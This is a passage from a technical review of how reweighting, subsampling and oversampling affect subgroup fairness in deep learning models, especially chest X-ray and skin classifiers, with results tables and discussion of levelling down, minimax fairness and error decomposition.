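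The loss function itself suggests why. Let $m$ be how far an example's raw score lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. For a well-classified example, the cross-entropy loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and a weight of nine gives

$$9e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\ln 9)} \approx e^{-(m-2.2)} .$$

So the weight has the same effect as moving the example 2.2 units closer to the boundary. This shift is large early in training, when $m$ might be 1 or 2. But once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all its scores, which increases $m$. When $m$ reaches 50, a shift of 2.2 has little effect.

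For linear classifiers, earlier theory had shown that such training converges to the boundary with the widest margin. The boundary's position depends on where the nearest examples lie, not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) formally explains the fading effect that Byrd and Lipton observed.

This explanation also fits the results with regularisation. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, limits how far the scores can grow, and the weights kept some influence when it was used. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, does not limit the scores and did not help. But if a developer relies on L2 regularisation, the effective strength of the weights depends on a setting that has nothing to do with the groups. L2 regularisation may also be unreliable. In a small replication, *Understand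 the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), weighting failed to correct an imbalance between classes, and L2 regularisation did not restore its effect.

Weights can still be useful in deep learning, because in ordinary use training may well stop while they still affect the model. Byrd and Lipton also tested a language model that developers usually fine-tune for three or four epochs, and its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle under the more extreme weights.

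Subsampling the images of one class, by contrast, shifted the networks' predictions towards the other class in their experiments, and weighting the loss to compensate did not shift them back.

### Memorisation and discarded data

The 2020 study by Sagawa and colleagues looked at what large networks learn about the small group when they fit its training examples perfectly. One task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, the set of celebrity faces with very few blond men, where a network can use being a woman as a shortcut for predicting blond hair. The researchers weighted the loss by combinations of sex and hair colour and varied the size of the network. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the test images in its worst group. The largest networks made no errors on the training images but misclassified more than 60% of the test images in their worst group. They had memorised the blond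 men in the training set without learning to recognise others.

The paper's explanation is that training favors solutions that memorise as few examples as possible. Suppose a hospital's image marking predicts the correct label for 950 of 1,000 X-rays, while the real sign of disease, which is faint, predicts it for 850. A network that relies on the marking has to memorise 50 exceptions, and one that relies on the real sign has to memorise 150. Weighting the 50 exceptions more heavily does not change these counts, but subsampling does. With 50 X-rays where the marking is right and 50 where it is wrong, a network that relies on the marking still has to memorise 50 exceptions, but one that relies on the real sign has to memorise only about 15.

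On CelebA, subsampling kept 3.4% of the training images, yet a large network trained on them had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best weighted network. Average error was about the same (11.1% and 11.3%). *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives a further theoretical reason why subsampling can help when extreme examples are fairly common. A large group then has more of them than a small one, and they can distort a boundary that depends on just a few points.

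Still, subsampling in the 900-and-100 example discards eight-ninths of the data on group A, including any that would also have helped the model with B. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) analysed a setting in which only the final layer of a network is trained. Subsampling there led to much higher error than weighting when the layer had many parameters relative to the number of examples. The best weight was also not simply the ratio of the group sizes. So neither method is better in general, and the better choice depends on how much of the network is trained and how many examples remain.

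Oversampling falls between the two. If the program draws 1,000 examples with replacement from the original 900 A patients and 100 B patients, half from each group, it will use about 384 different A patients and almost all the B patients, with each B patient appearing five times on average. If training stops there, the result resembles subsampling. If it continues for many epochs, the network sees the rest of group A but also has many more chances to memorise the same 100 B patients.

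### Simple balancing against specialised methods

By 2021, researchers had developed more elaborate methods for improving worst-group accuracy. The best known is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. In practice, the training program tracks each group's loss and gives more weight to groups with high loss.

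Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared such methods with plain resampling. They used CelebA and three other standard benchmarks:

- Waterbirds consists of pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds. The task is to tell water birds from land birds, and the background is the shortcut.
- MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences. The model must decide whether they contradict each other, and words such as "never" are the shortcut.
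- CivilComments consists of online comments that may be toxic. The shortcut is any mention of an identity such as a religion.

The comparison included Just Train Twice, which trains a model briefly and then trains a new one with extra copies of the examples the first model misclassified. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. "Both" means balancing by attribute and class together.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
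|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Subsampling by class | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Oversampling by class | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Subsampling by both | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Oversampling by both | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

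Group DRO had the best average only because of MultiNLI. On the other three benchmarks, subsampling by both averaged slightly higher (82.2 against 81.3), and an epoch took 5 minutes, compared with 39 for group DRO. The authors think MultiNLI is different because negation words appear in only a small part of the data, so full balancing does more harm than good. Subsampling by both also depended least on regularisation. With weak regularisation and no early stopping, its average fell by 1.5 points, compared with 12 for oversampling by both.

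All seven methods used attribute labels to select settings and the stopping point, even those that ignore attributes in training. Selecting by average accuracy instead lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 to 24 points. A hospital that does not record patients' race therefore could not expect similar results for racial groups.

### Later failures and newer methods

In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) used three of the same benchmarks but tuned each method less carefully. They balanced only by class and trained their networks to fit the data almost perfectly. On CelebA and CivilComments, oversampling and weighting initially raised worst-group accuracy, but it then collapsed to about the level of training without balancing. They attribute this to overfitting on the smallest group within the smaller class, such as blond men. Stopping early seemed to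 prevent the collapse, but a developer without attribute labels cannot measure worst-group accuracy directly to decide when to stop.

Subsampling by class avoided the collapse but failed on Waterbirds. Land birds are the larger class, and only 184 of their 3,682 pictures have a water background. Cutting the land birds to match the 1,113 water birds leaves about 56 of those 184. In CelebA, blond men belong to the smaller class, so subsampling keeps all 1,387 of them and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. The same procedure can therefore help or harm a small group depending on which class it falls in.

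LaBonte and colleagues also tried partly subsampling the larger class, then oversampling the smaller one to close the remaining gap. This gave the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (81.1%) and CivilComments (77.6%), while plain subsampling remained best on CelebA (74.1%). With suitable balancing, larger networks generally did better on the worst group. These networks had already learned general features from other data before fine-tuning, which may explain the apparent conflict with the 2020 result.

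A popular later approach retrains only the final layer. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that doing this on data held out from the original training substantially improved worst-group performance. The final layer has far fewer parameters with which to memorise examples, but retraining it can still fail. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) balanced by attribute and class together and found that most combinations of method and dataset stayed stable, although weighting collapsed on MultiNLI.

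Very small groups remain a problem for all these methods. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026), group DRO and last-layer retraining raised the average accuracy across groups by 1 to 10 points on three image tasks. The results fluctuated, most likely because the data used to choose the final model had only two examples from each minority group, which is far too few to judge a model reliably.

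Some newer methods weight individual examples instead of whole groups. The method in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) gives high weights to images where the shortcut fails and to ambiguous images, such as birds in front of a background between land and water. It needs attribute labels only in the validation data, yet it matched or beat several methods that use them for the whole training set.

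### Which groups to balance

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) show in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* that balancing the groups that show a gap can completely fail to address its cause. For example, if a model is less accurate for women, balancing women and men may not correct what makes it less accurate.

In one of their four experiments, the task was to detect pleural effusion in CheXpert images. The researchers selected training images so that patients with a pacemaker usually had an effusion and patients without one usually did not. This link held for 95% of the images from one sex and 80% of those from the other. A standard model learned to use pacemakers as a shortcut. Its accuracy was 90% on new images with the same link and 66% on the test images, which had no such link. On the images with the link, accuracy also differed by 12 points between the sexes, so the problem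 looked like a disparity between the sexes.

Balancing by sex, or by sex and diagnosis, changed nothing because each sex already made up half of the training images and effusions were equally common in both. Balancing by pacemaker and diagnosis removed the shortcut but left a smaller imbalance, because 80% of the images that contradicted the shortcut came from one sex. Balancing by all three variables removed that imbalance too.

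The authors repeated this design with handwritten digits, celebrity photographs and online comments. In the table, "attribute" is the shortcut (the pacemaker in the X-rays) and "visible group" is the variable that showed the gap (sex). Accuracy is averaged over the four datasets and over resampling and group DRO. The distance is a statistical measure of how much the rebalanced training data still differ from the test data, where 0 means an identical mix.

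| Balanced by | Distance from test data | Accuracy in worse visible group | Gap between visible groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard training) | 0.527 | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Visible group | 0.527 | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Attribute and label | 0.113 | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| All three | 0 | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Balancing by the visible group made results slightly worse on average, though by less than the variation between runs. Balancing by the right groups improved results by much more than that. Moderate mistakes in the attribute labels did little damage. Splitting groups more finely than necessary did not hurt, which is reassuring for a developer unsure how narrow to make the groups.

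The main difficulty is finding the right attribute to balance. Alloula and colleagues created the shortcut themselves and knew that it would be absent from the test data. A hospital would have to discover the shortcut and label it in its images. The experiments also cover only gaps that come from shortcuts, so they do not show what to balance when a group has too few examples or its labels are wrong.

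### Balancing a billion captioned images

In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested rebalancing outside medicine and on a much larger scale. They trained more than 150 versions of CLIP, each on a billion image-text pairs. CLIP is a type of model that learns from captioned web images how well a text fits a picture.

They distinguished two kinds of bias. A model has representation bias if it tends to favor "man" over "woman" for pictures that give no evidence of either, and association bias if it links an occupation more strongly with one gender. This distinction resembles the one between balancing by group alone and balancing by group and class together.

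Their algorithm gives each example a weight $q$ between 0 and 1 and keeps the example with that probability. Let $s$ be 1 for a picture of a man and 0 for a woman, let $\pi$ be the target share of men, and let $y$ be 1 if the picture shows a given occupation. The weights must bring the share of men close to the target overall,

$$\left|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s-\pi)]\right| \le \epsilon_R ,$$

and also within each occupation,

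$$\left|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s-\pi)\,y]\right| \le \epsilon_D ,$$

where $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_D$ are small tolerances. The algorithm could meet these conditions while keeping 90% of the data.

Balancing the data reduced both kinds of bias, but its timing mattered mainly for representation bias. That bias depended mostly on the last data the model trained on, so using balanced data for only the final 10% of training largely corrected it. Association bias depended on how much of the whole training used balanced data, whether early or late. A short round of fine-tuning on balanced data is therefore a poor remedy for learned stereotypes.

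The researchers also tried to break the links between gender and related objects, such as computers and briefcases, in case these served as indirect cues. This further reduced representation bias but made association bias worse, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

Even at its best, balancing left much of the association bias in place. In a test with a newer model and cleaner data, the researchers showed the model one man and one woman and asked which had a given occupation. For the occupation with the largest bias, balancing reduced the gap between how often the model chose each gender from 39 to 30 points on one set of faces and from 38 to 34 on another. The model's general performance improved slightly. Balancing had made the earlier models better at classifying images but worse at matching them with captions, partly because it removed many pictures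 of people.

The authors suggest that rebalancing can work here, despite Byrd and Lipton's results, partly because there is so much data. A model that sees most of its billion examples only once or twice has little chance to memorise them.

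## What rebalancing has achieved in medical models

Rebalancing has worked much less well on medical images than on benchmarks such as Waterbirds, where researchers know the shortcut. In hospital data, a gap may have several causes at once.

### Nine alternatives to standard training

In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022), Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues compared standard training with nine alternatives, using all the images in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. They trained separate models for three labels (fracture, pneumothorax and "no finding") and grouped patients by race, by sex and by age in four bands.

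One alternative oversampled the smaller groups until all groups counted equally, which balances by group alone. Another trained a separate model for each group. Three methods aimed to improve results for the patients on whom the model performed worst: group DRO, Just Train Twice, and a method in which a second network learns to put more weight on patients for whom the first network predicts poorly. The other four tried to equalise true-positive and false-positive rates across groups, most of them by penalising the network when its scores for sick patients, or for healthy ones, differed between groups.

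The researchers trained five models for every setting and chose the settings by worst-group AUC. They compared each method with oversampling and estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test images and the five models. No method did significantly better than oversampling on any measure. Just Train Twice and the second-network method seemed to do worse, and their risk estimates were less accurate. Idrissi and colleagues had also found, outside medicine, that plain balancing performed about as well as most specialised methods.

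This is weak evidence for balancing itself. Oversampling was hard to beat mainly because the other methods didn't help much. It beat standard training only in some cases, mainly on AUC, and large gaps by age remained. For "no finding" in MIMIC-CXR, every model had a much lower AUC for older patients.

Wrong labels may be part of the reason. A radiologist on the team read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the labeling program had marked "no finding", about 200 for each combination of sex and racial group. Only 64% of these labels were right. Accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or race, but it did by age, with the lowest accuracy for patients over 80 and the highest for those aged 18 to 40. This matches the pattern in the models' results. Oversampling the oldest patients would also repeat their wrong labels.

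The authors caution that older patients often have several illnesses, which makes their reports harder for both the program and the radiologist to label. The check also covered only reports that the program had marked as normal, so it could not detect healthy patients whom the program had marked as sick.

### Eleven algorithms on ten datasets

In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) ran a broader comparison with more than 7,000 models. They compared eleven algorithms, including standard training, oversampling by group and group DRO, on ten public datasets of chest X-rays, skin photographs, eye images, CT scans and brain MRI. The datasets ranged in size from about 100 scans to 371,000 X-rays.

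Many of the datasets are too small for any single result to mean much, so the authors ranked the algorithms within each of 18 combinations of dataset and patient attribute, and tested whether the average ranks differed by more than chance would explain. The table shows the average ranks of four algorithms, where 1 is the best possible and 11 the worst.

| | Worst-group AUC | Gap in AUC | Overall AUC |
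|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 5.1 | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| Oversampling by group | 6.1 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Group DRO | 5.7 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| SWAD | 2.8 | 6.4 | 2.8 |

No algorithm was significantly better than standard training on any of the three measures. Oversampling had the worst average rank for the size of the gap. However, with eleven algorithms and only 18 comparisons, two average ranks must differ by roughly 3.5 places to count as significant. The results therefore do not prove that oversampling is useless or harmful, but they give no sign of a general benefit.

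SWAD had the best ranks for worst-group and overall AUC. It averages the network's parameters over many training steps, without using information about patients' groups. Its rank for the gap between groups was below average because it also helped groups for which the model already performed well.

The method of choosing the final model had a clearer effect than most of the algorithms. Training with different settings produces many candidate models, and developers usually keep the one with the best overall result. Zong and colleagues also tried discarding every candidate that another one matched or beat in all groups, then keeping the one with the highest worst-group AUC. Even with standard training, this rule significantly improved results for the worst-served group without a significant loss in overall AUC.

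Rebalancing produced small improvements in large datasets. With patients grouped by age, it raised worst-group AUC from 0.806 to 0.811 in MIMIC-CXR and from 0.780 to 0.784 in CheXpert. In a set of about 300 lung scans, worst-group AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.65, but that figure is very uncertain because there were so few patients.

### Oversampling by group, by class and by both

Zong and colleagues examined resampling more closely on two datasets, MIMIC-CXR and HAM10000, a collection of about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions. They oversampled by group, by class, or by both. They compared patients by one attribute at a time and also by combinations of attributes, which formed 20 groups in MIMIC-CXR and 8 in HAM10000. The table gives worst-group AUC.

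| | Standard | By group | By class | By both | SWAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, race | 0.855 | 0.853 | 0.855 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| X-rays, sex | 0.856 | 0.853 | 0.855 | 0.854 | 0.862 |
| X-rays, age | 0.811 | 0.710 | 0.747 | 0.732 | 0.822 |
| X-rays, 20 combined groups | 0.724 | 0.743 | 0.733 | 0.742 | 0.760 |
| Skin, sex | 0.865 | 0.862 | 0.874 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Skin, age | 0.775 | 0.827 | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.867 |
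| Skin, 8 combined groups | 0.786 | 0.693 | 0.796 | 0.751 | 0.813 |

In the X-rays, oversampling made almost no difference by race or sex. For the 20 combined groups, all three versions helped the worst-served group slightly. Oversampling by group raised that group's AUC the most, by 0.019, but overall AUC fell from 0.863 to 0.851. The AUC gap between the best- and worst-served groups shrank from 0.189 to 0.116. These figures imply that the best-served group's AUC fell from about 0.91 to 0.86, which accounts for roughly three-quarters of the narrowing.

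The apparently large fall in the gap between age groups is hard to interpret. If the reported gap is right, oversampling by group also cut the AUC of the best-served age group from 0.86 to 0.78, yet overall AUC fell by less than 0.01. Part of the difference may therefore come from how the authors evaluated the age groups.

In the skin results, oversampling by group helped in the comparison by age but hurt in the comparison by age and sex combined. The skin test set has only about 1,000 photographs, with about 20 in the smallest of the eight age-and-sex groups. The smallest of the 20 groups in MIMIC-CXR has about 40 test images. The published table gives no margins of error, so differences of a few hundredths may be due to chance.

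In both datasets, the worst-served combined group was neither the smallest nor the one with the most uneven mix of sick and healthy patients, so a shortage of examples was probably not the main cause. The authors suggest that label errors matter in the X-rays, where oversampling may multiply wrong labels. For the skin photographs, they point to skin tone, which the dataset does not record. Lesions are often harder to see on darker skin, and balancing by age or sex does not correct for that.

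### Balanced fine-tuning of pre-trained networks

Developers can rebalance the labeled data they use to train a foundation model further (fine-tuning), but they usually have no control over the images it first learned from (pre-training).

Khan, Afzal and colleagues (2023), in *How Fair are Medical Imaging Foundation Models?*, tested whether balanced fine-tuning is enough. They fine-tuned six networks, three pre-trained on everyday photographs and three on chest X-rays, each on 76,205 CheXpert images. They resampled the test set to balance the groups and equalize their disease rates, and measured the subgroup gap as the difference in AUC between the best- and worst-served groups.

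The networks that had learned from X-rays were slightly better overall but had slightly larger gaps. The three X-ray networks combined had an AUC of 0.816, with gaps of 0.014 by sex and 0.031 by race. The three photograph networks combined had an AUC of 0.804, with gaps of 0.008 by sex and 0.029 by race. The X-ray networks tended to favor White and Asian patients, who make up most of CheXpert, while the photograph networks tended to favor Black patients.

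To balance the fine-tuning data, the researchers cut each racial group to the size of the smallest. About 78% of the patients are White, 15% Asian and 7% Black, so this would leave only around 16,000 images. They also selected the White patients to make the numbers of men and women more equal.

Some networks pre-trained on X-rays had a larger racial gap than a network with no pre-training, but after the fine-tuning data was balanced, all the pre-trained networks that the researchers compared had a smaller gap than the one without pre-training. Balancing most helped a network pre-trained to fill in hidden parts of X-rays. Networks pre-trained on photographs were still fairer than those pre-trained on X-rays in most comparisons. All of them were fine-tuned on the same balanced data, so Khan and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to pre-training.

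That is a reasonable explanation for differences between the networks, but it does not explain the gaps they all share. If racial groups differ in disease rates or labeling errors, balancing the fine-tuning data by race leaves those differences in place. The experiment also cannot show how much of each gap balancing removed. The balanced training set was so much smaller that results before and after balancing are not directly comparable, as the authors note.

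They suggest that pre-training on balanced data might help, but it would mean using fewer images. In their own tests, larger pre-training sets reduced the gaps only slightly, if at all. The racial gap stayed between 0.028 and 0.029 whether pre-training used 30% of CheXpert, all of it, or all of it plus the NIH data. The gap by sex was 0.015 with either amount of CheXpert alone and 0.013 with both datasets.

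### Weighting compared with moving the threshold

Whether a model misses a diagnosis depends on the model's scores, which weighting changes, and on the decision threshold. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of weighting and threshold for rare findings, using 78,946 test images from MIMIC-CXR and 1,500 from VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese dataset.

The researchers trained the same type of network in several ways. One version used an asymmetric loss, which gives less weight to easy negative examples. Another added weights for each finding, so that rare ones counted for more. A third weighted each combination of finding and patient group by how often it appeared in the training data, up to a limit. All of these used the thresholds that gave the highest F1 scores.

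In the last step, they kept the third version and changed only its thresholds for rare findings. They set these to detect as many cases as possible in the worst-served group while keeping at least 5% of positive results correct. Each finding still had one threshold for everyone. The table shows the share of rare findings that each version missed.

| | VinDr-CXR | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 67% | 86% |
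| Asymmetric loss | 55% | 86% |
| Asymmetric loss, weighted by finding | 61% | 85% |
| Group DRO | 54% | 89% |
| Asymmetric loss, weighted by finding and group | 47% | 87% |
| The same model with new thresholds | 27% | 74% |

In VinDr-CXR, both steps seemed to help. Weighting by finding and group lowered the miss rate by 14 points compared with weighting by finding alone (95% interval 4 to 29), and the new thresholds lowered it by another 21 points (4 to 35). But these estimates are uncertain because the test set has only 56 positive labels for rare findings. Most of the improvement from the new thresholds came from three findings, where missed cases fell from 32 out of 46 to 4. The results for separate groups are even less certain, because only about half the test images have a usable record of the patient's sex and less than a third record age.

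MIMIC-CXR has 2,889 positive labels for rare findings, so its results are more reliable. On this dataset, weighting by finding and group did not reduce the overall miss rate. In the worst-served racial group, the miss rate was 96.0% with standard training, 94.5% with weighting, and 88.0% with weighting and new thresholds. The new thresholds worked just as well without the weights, reducing the overall miss rate to 73% with the asymmetric loss alone, compared with 74% for the weighted model.

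The improvement came with more false alarms. Positive results for rare findings rose from 6 to 19 per 100 images in MIMIC-CXR, where there are only about 4 true findings per 100 images, and from 5 to 39 in VinDr-CXR. When at least 10% of positive results had to be correct, the model produced 7 per 100 images in MIMIC-CXR but missed 81% of cases. Pham and colleagues think each clinic should choose the threshold based on how much extra work it can accept, and they do not present their method as ready for use.

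### Levelling down

A gap can close because the worse-served group's results improve or because the better-served group's results get worse. Suppose a model misses 10% of disease cases in men and 20% in women. One remedy raises the men's rate to 20%, which closes the gap but helps no women and doubles the number of sick men the model misses. Philosophers call this levelling down. Another remedy lowers the rates to 8% for men and 15% for women, which leaves a gap of 7 points but helps both groups.

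Zhang and colleagues got even worse results when they tested three of the methods that penalise differences between racial groups. With a penalty of zero, these methods are the same as oversampling. As the researchers increased the penalty, no group improved on any overall measure, and whenever the model found a larger share of the positive cases, it also produced more false positives. A large enough penalty did equalise both error rates, but it greatly reduced the AUC and made the risk estimates less accurate for every group. Zong and colleagues cite earlier work on large image models in which equalising methods usually made results worse for the better-served group, and often for both.

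Rebalancing can also make results worse for a group, even though it includes no penalty for differences. In the simulated data of *Reweighting is not Harmless*, fewer positive results for a higher-risk minority also meant more missed cases. The formula for the weights is

$$w = \frac{P(\text{group}) \times P(\text{class})}{P(\text{group and class})} ,$$

which is above 1 for combinations that are rarer than they would be if group and disease were unrelated. In one set of simulations, 13.5% of a minority group and 10% of the majority had the disease, and the model missed more cases in the majority. Weighting reduced the gap in miss rates from 10.3 points to 2.1. But the minority's miss rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, which is about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members of the group. This rise accounted for 74% of the narrowing. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a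 developer who looked only at accuracy and the gap would think that the remedy had worked at no cost.

A minority is especially exposed to this effect because of how the weights change the scores. In logistic regression with group membership as an input, they shift a group's scores by

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{disease}) - \operatorname{logit} P(\text{disease} \mid \text{group}) ,$$

where $\operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The first term depends on the disease rate in the whole population, which lies close to the majority's rate because most people belong to the majority. In this example it is 10.7%, so the minority's scores fall by 0.26. When the higher-risk group was the majority instead, its scores fell by only 0.07, and its losses accounted for 15% of the narrowing.

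These results assume that the labels are accurate and that the model is given each person's group. A typical X-ray model receives only the image and can at most infer the group from it. If doctors fail to record many of a minority's cases, that group's disease rate will look too low in the data, and raising the model's scores for the group may correct an error. In the simulations, weighting did help a minority with a lower recorded disease rate, reducing its miss rate by 11 points.

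Zhang and colleagues and Zong and colleagues both make a case for judging a model by its results in the worst-served group. This standard, known as minimax fairness, looks for the model

$$h^* = \arg\min_h \max_g \epsilon_g(h) ,$$

where $\epsilon_g(h)$ is the error of model $h$ in group $g$. In the example with men and women, it prefers the second remedy, because its worst miss rate is 15% instead of 20%.

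Zhang and colleagues give several reasons for putting the best possible results for the worst-served group ahead of equal results across groups. Developers can always equalise a model that is the best possible for the worst-served group by worsening its results for everyone else, but turning an equal model into the best one for that group is much harder. Standards of equality can also conflict when disease rates differ between groups. Equalising error rates tends to change the level of risk at which patients in some groups receive treatment, and the new level may not match clinical guidelines.

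Zong and colleagues think the right fairness standard depends on how a model is used. In diagnosis, finding more disease in one group does not have to mean finding less in another, but giving one patient an intensive care bed may leave none for someone else. They argue that equality between groups matters more when resources are scarce.

Minimax fairness also has weaknesses. It allows a gap to grow as long as the worst-served group does no worse, as sometimes happened with SWAD. It also ignores losses in all other groups until one of them becomes the worst-served. If disease is harder to see in the oldest patients, a developer could accept large losses among younger patients for a tiny improvement among the oldest. Both papers therefore also recommend Pareto optimality, which rules out any model if another would be better for at least one group and worse for none. This excludes a model that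 harms everyone, but it does not determine how much one group should lose for another's benefit.

### Gaps at other hospitals

*The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports more success in closing gaps, at least at the hospital that supplied the training data. The team trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, covering four labels, four ways of grouping patients and six algorithms. The algorithms included standard training, resampling, group DRO and two methods that try to remove demographic information from the network's internal features.

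With standard training, the share of enlarged hearts that the model missed differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Group DRO and one of the methods that remove demographic information could close this gap while keeping the overall AUC similar. The researchers found the same pattern for other diseases and attributes, and in skin and eye images.

This result does not necessarily contradict the finding that equalising methods make every group worse, because the two studies had different goals. Zhang and colleagues tried to equalise two error rates, while Yang and colleagues measured only the share of sick patients whom the model classified as healthy. Shifting one group's scores relative to the shared threshold can equalise that share without changing the model's AUC within either group.

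The correction still had drawbacks. For "no finding", models with smaller gaps by age had lower average F1 scores. They also had larger differences between age groups in the accuracy of their risk estimates (correlation −0.85).

The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals. Models with a higher AUC in Boston generally had a higher AUC elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. In 5 of the 16 combinations of label and patient attribute, the correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was negative, so models that looked fairer in Boston tended to be less fair at other hospitals. In another 3, the correlation was positive but below 0.5. The correlation was 0.98 for pleural effusion and age, but −0.50 for pneumothorax and combinations of sex and race. A developer with data from only one hospital could not easily tell whether a model that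 was fairer there would also be fairer elsewhere.

A gap between subgroups can appear when a model is used at a new hospital. A "no finding" model trained on CheXpert had almost identical underdiagnosis rates for women and men on CheXpert's own test images. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women but only 0.8 for men, leaving it 3.2 points higher for women. Balancing women and men in CheXpert would not necessarily prevent this, because the new gap came from how the change of hospital affected each sex.

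Zong and colleagues also tested models on datasets they had not been trained on. They trained models on each of two X-ray datasets and tested them on the other, and trained models on one set of brain scans and tested them on another. Across eight comparisons, oversampling had an average rank of 5.5 for worst-group AUC, behind standard training at 3.9 and SWAD at 1.8. None of the algorithms was significantly better than standard training in these tests either.

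Yang and colleagues found that the fairest models at new hospitals were often those whose features contained the least demographic information. In the Boston data, models whose features better predicted a patient's age also tended to have larger gaps by age for "no finding" (correlation 0.82). A developer can measure how much demographic information a model's features contain before deploying it elsewhere, by training a simple classifier on them, as researchers did with CheXzero. But these findings are correlations across models with many different settings, so they do not prove that removing demographic information makes a model fairer.

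## Which part of a gap new examples can close

Rebalancing changes how much existing patients count in training. Adding new patients gives the model new information, but this helps only with the part of a gap that comes from having too few examples. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) separate that part from the rest.

### Noise, bias and variance

Imagine training the same type of model many times, each time on a different random sample of patients. The models will disagree about some patients. Chen and colleagues compare the models' majority verdict on each patient with the best prediction that any model could make from the same inputs. A group's error rate then has three parts:

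- Noise is the error that even the best possible prediction makes, because the inputs do not settle the outcome. Two patients can have the same X-ray when only one of them has the disease.
- Bias is the error that arises when the majority verdict differs from the best possible prediction, usually because the type of model is too simple to fit the group. In this technical sense, the word does not mean unfairness.
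- Variance is the error that arises when a single model departs from the majority verdict, because it learned from a limited sample. (Where the majority is wrong, departing from it lowers the error, so those cases count as negative.)

If $N$, $B$ and $V$ are the averages of these parts in groups 0 and 1, the gap is

$$\Gamma = \left|(N_0 - N_1) + (B_0 - B_1) + (V_0 - V_1)\right| .$$

Here is an invented example:

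| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 8% | 12% | 4 points |
| Bias | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| Variance | 3% | 9% | 6 points |
| Total error | 12% | 22% | 10 points |

More examples reduce only the variance, so even unlimited examples of both groups would only narrow the gap from 10 points to 4. A more flexible model would not help either, because the remaining difference is noise. Reducing it requires a measurement, such as a blood test, that can tell sick and healthy B patients apart where the X-ray cannot. Noise is also why the ideal model in the earlier example still missed more disease in one group.

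Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, a model without new information can equalise the groups' error rates only by levelling down, which means predicting worse than it could for at least one group.

Noise is hard to measure directly, especially with inputs as complex as images. A practical alternative is to train on increasingly large samples and track the gap between groups. One experiment did this with US census data, predicting whether people earned over $50,000. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the difference between men's and women's false-negative rates shrank by 40%. It was 6 percentage points with the full training set, and the fitted curve levelled off at about 4. The difference in false-positive rates was already at the level where its curve flattened, about 8 points, so more data of the same kind would probably not reduce it.

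Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. The authors think the available data may explain managers' pay better for men, in which case recording jobs in finer categories could help.

In a second case, they predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, though they made up only 3% of the data and White patients made up 71%. Black and Hispanic patients died at similar rates (10.9% and 10.3%), yet the model's error rates for them were very different. Some of the differences between groups shrank with more data. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, so a hospital could look for missing measurements or collect more cases among those patients specifically.

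The decomposition takes the labels as correct, so it does not cover gaps that come from labeling errors.

### How quickly a group's error falls

A model can also learn about one group from another group's patients. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, allow for this with a scaling law, a formula for how error changes with the amount of data. They approximate the model's loss in group $g$ as

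$$\text{loss}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g ,$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples from the group and $n$ is the number from all groups together. The constants $\sigma_g$ and $\tau_g$ determine how much each kind of example matters, and the exponents $p$ and $q$ determine how fast the returns diminish. The floor $\delta_g$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, which corresponds to noise and bias in the decomposition by Chen and colleagues.

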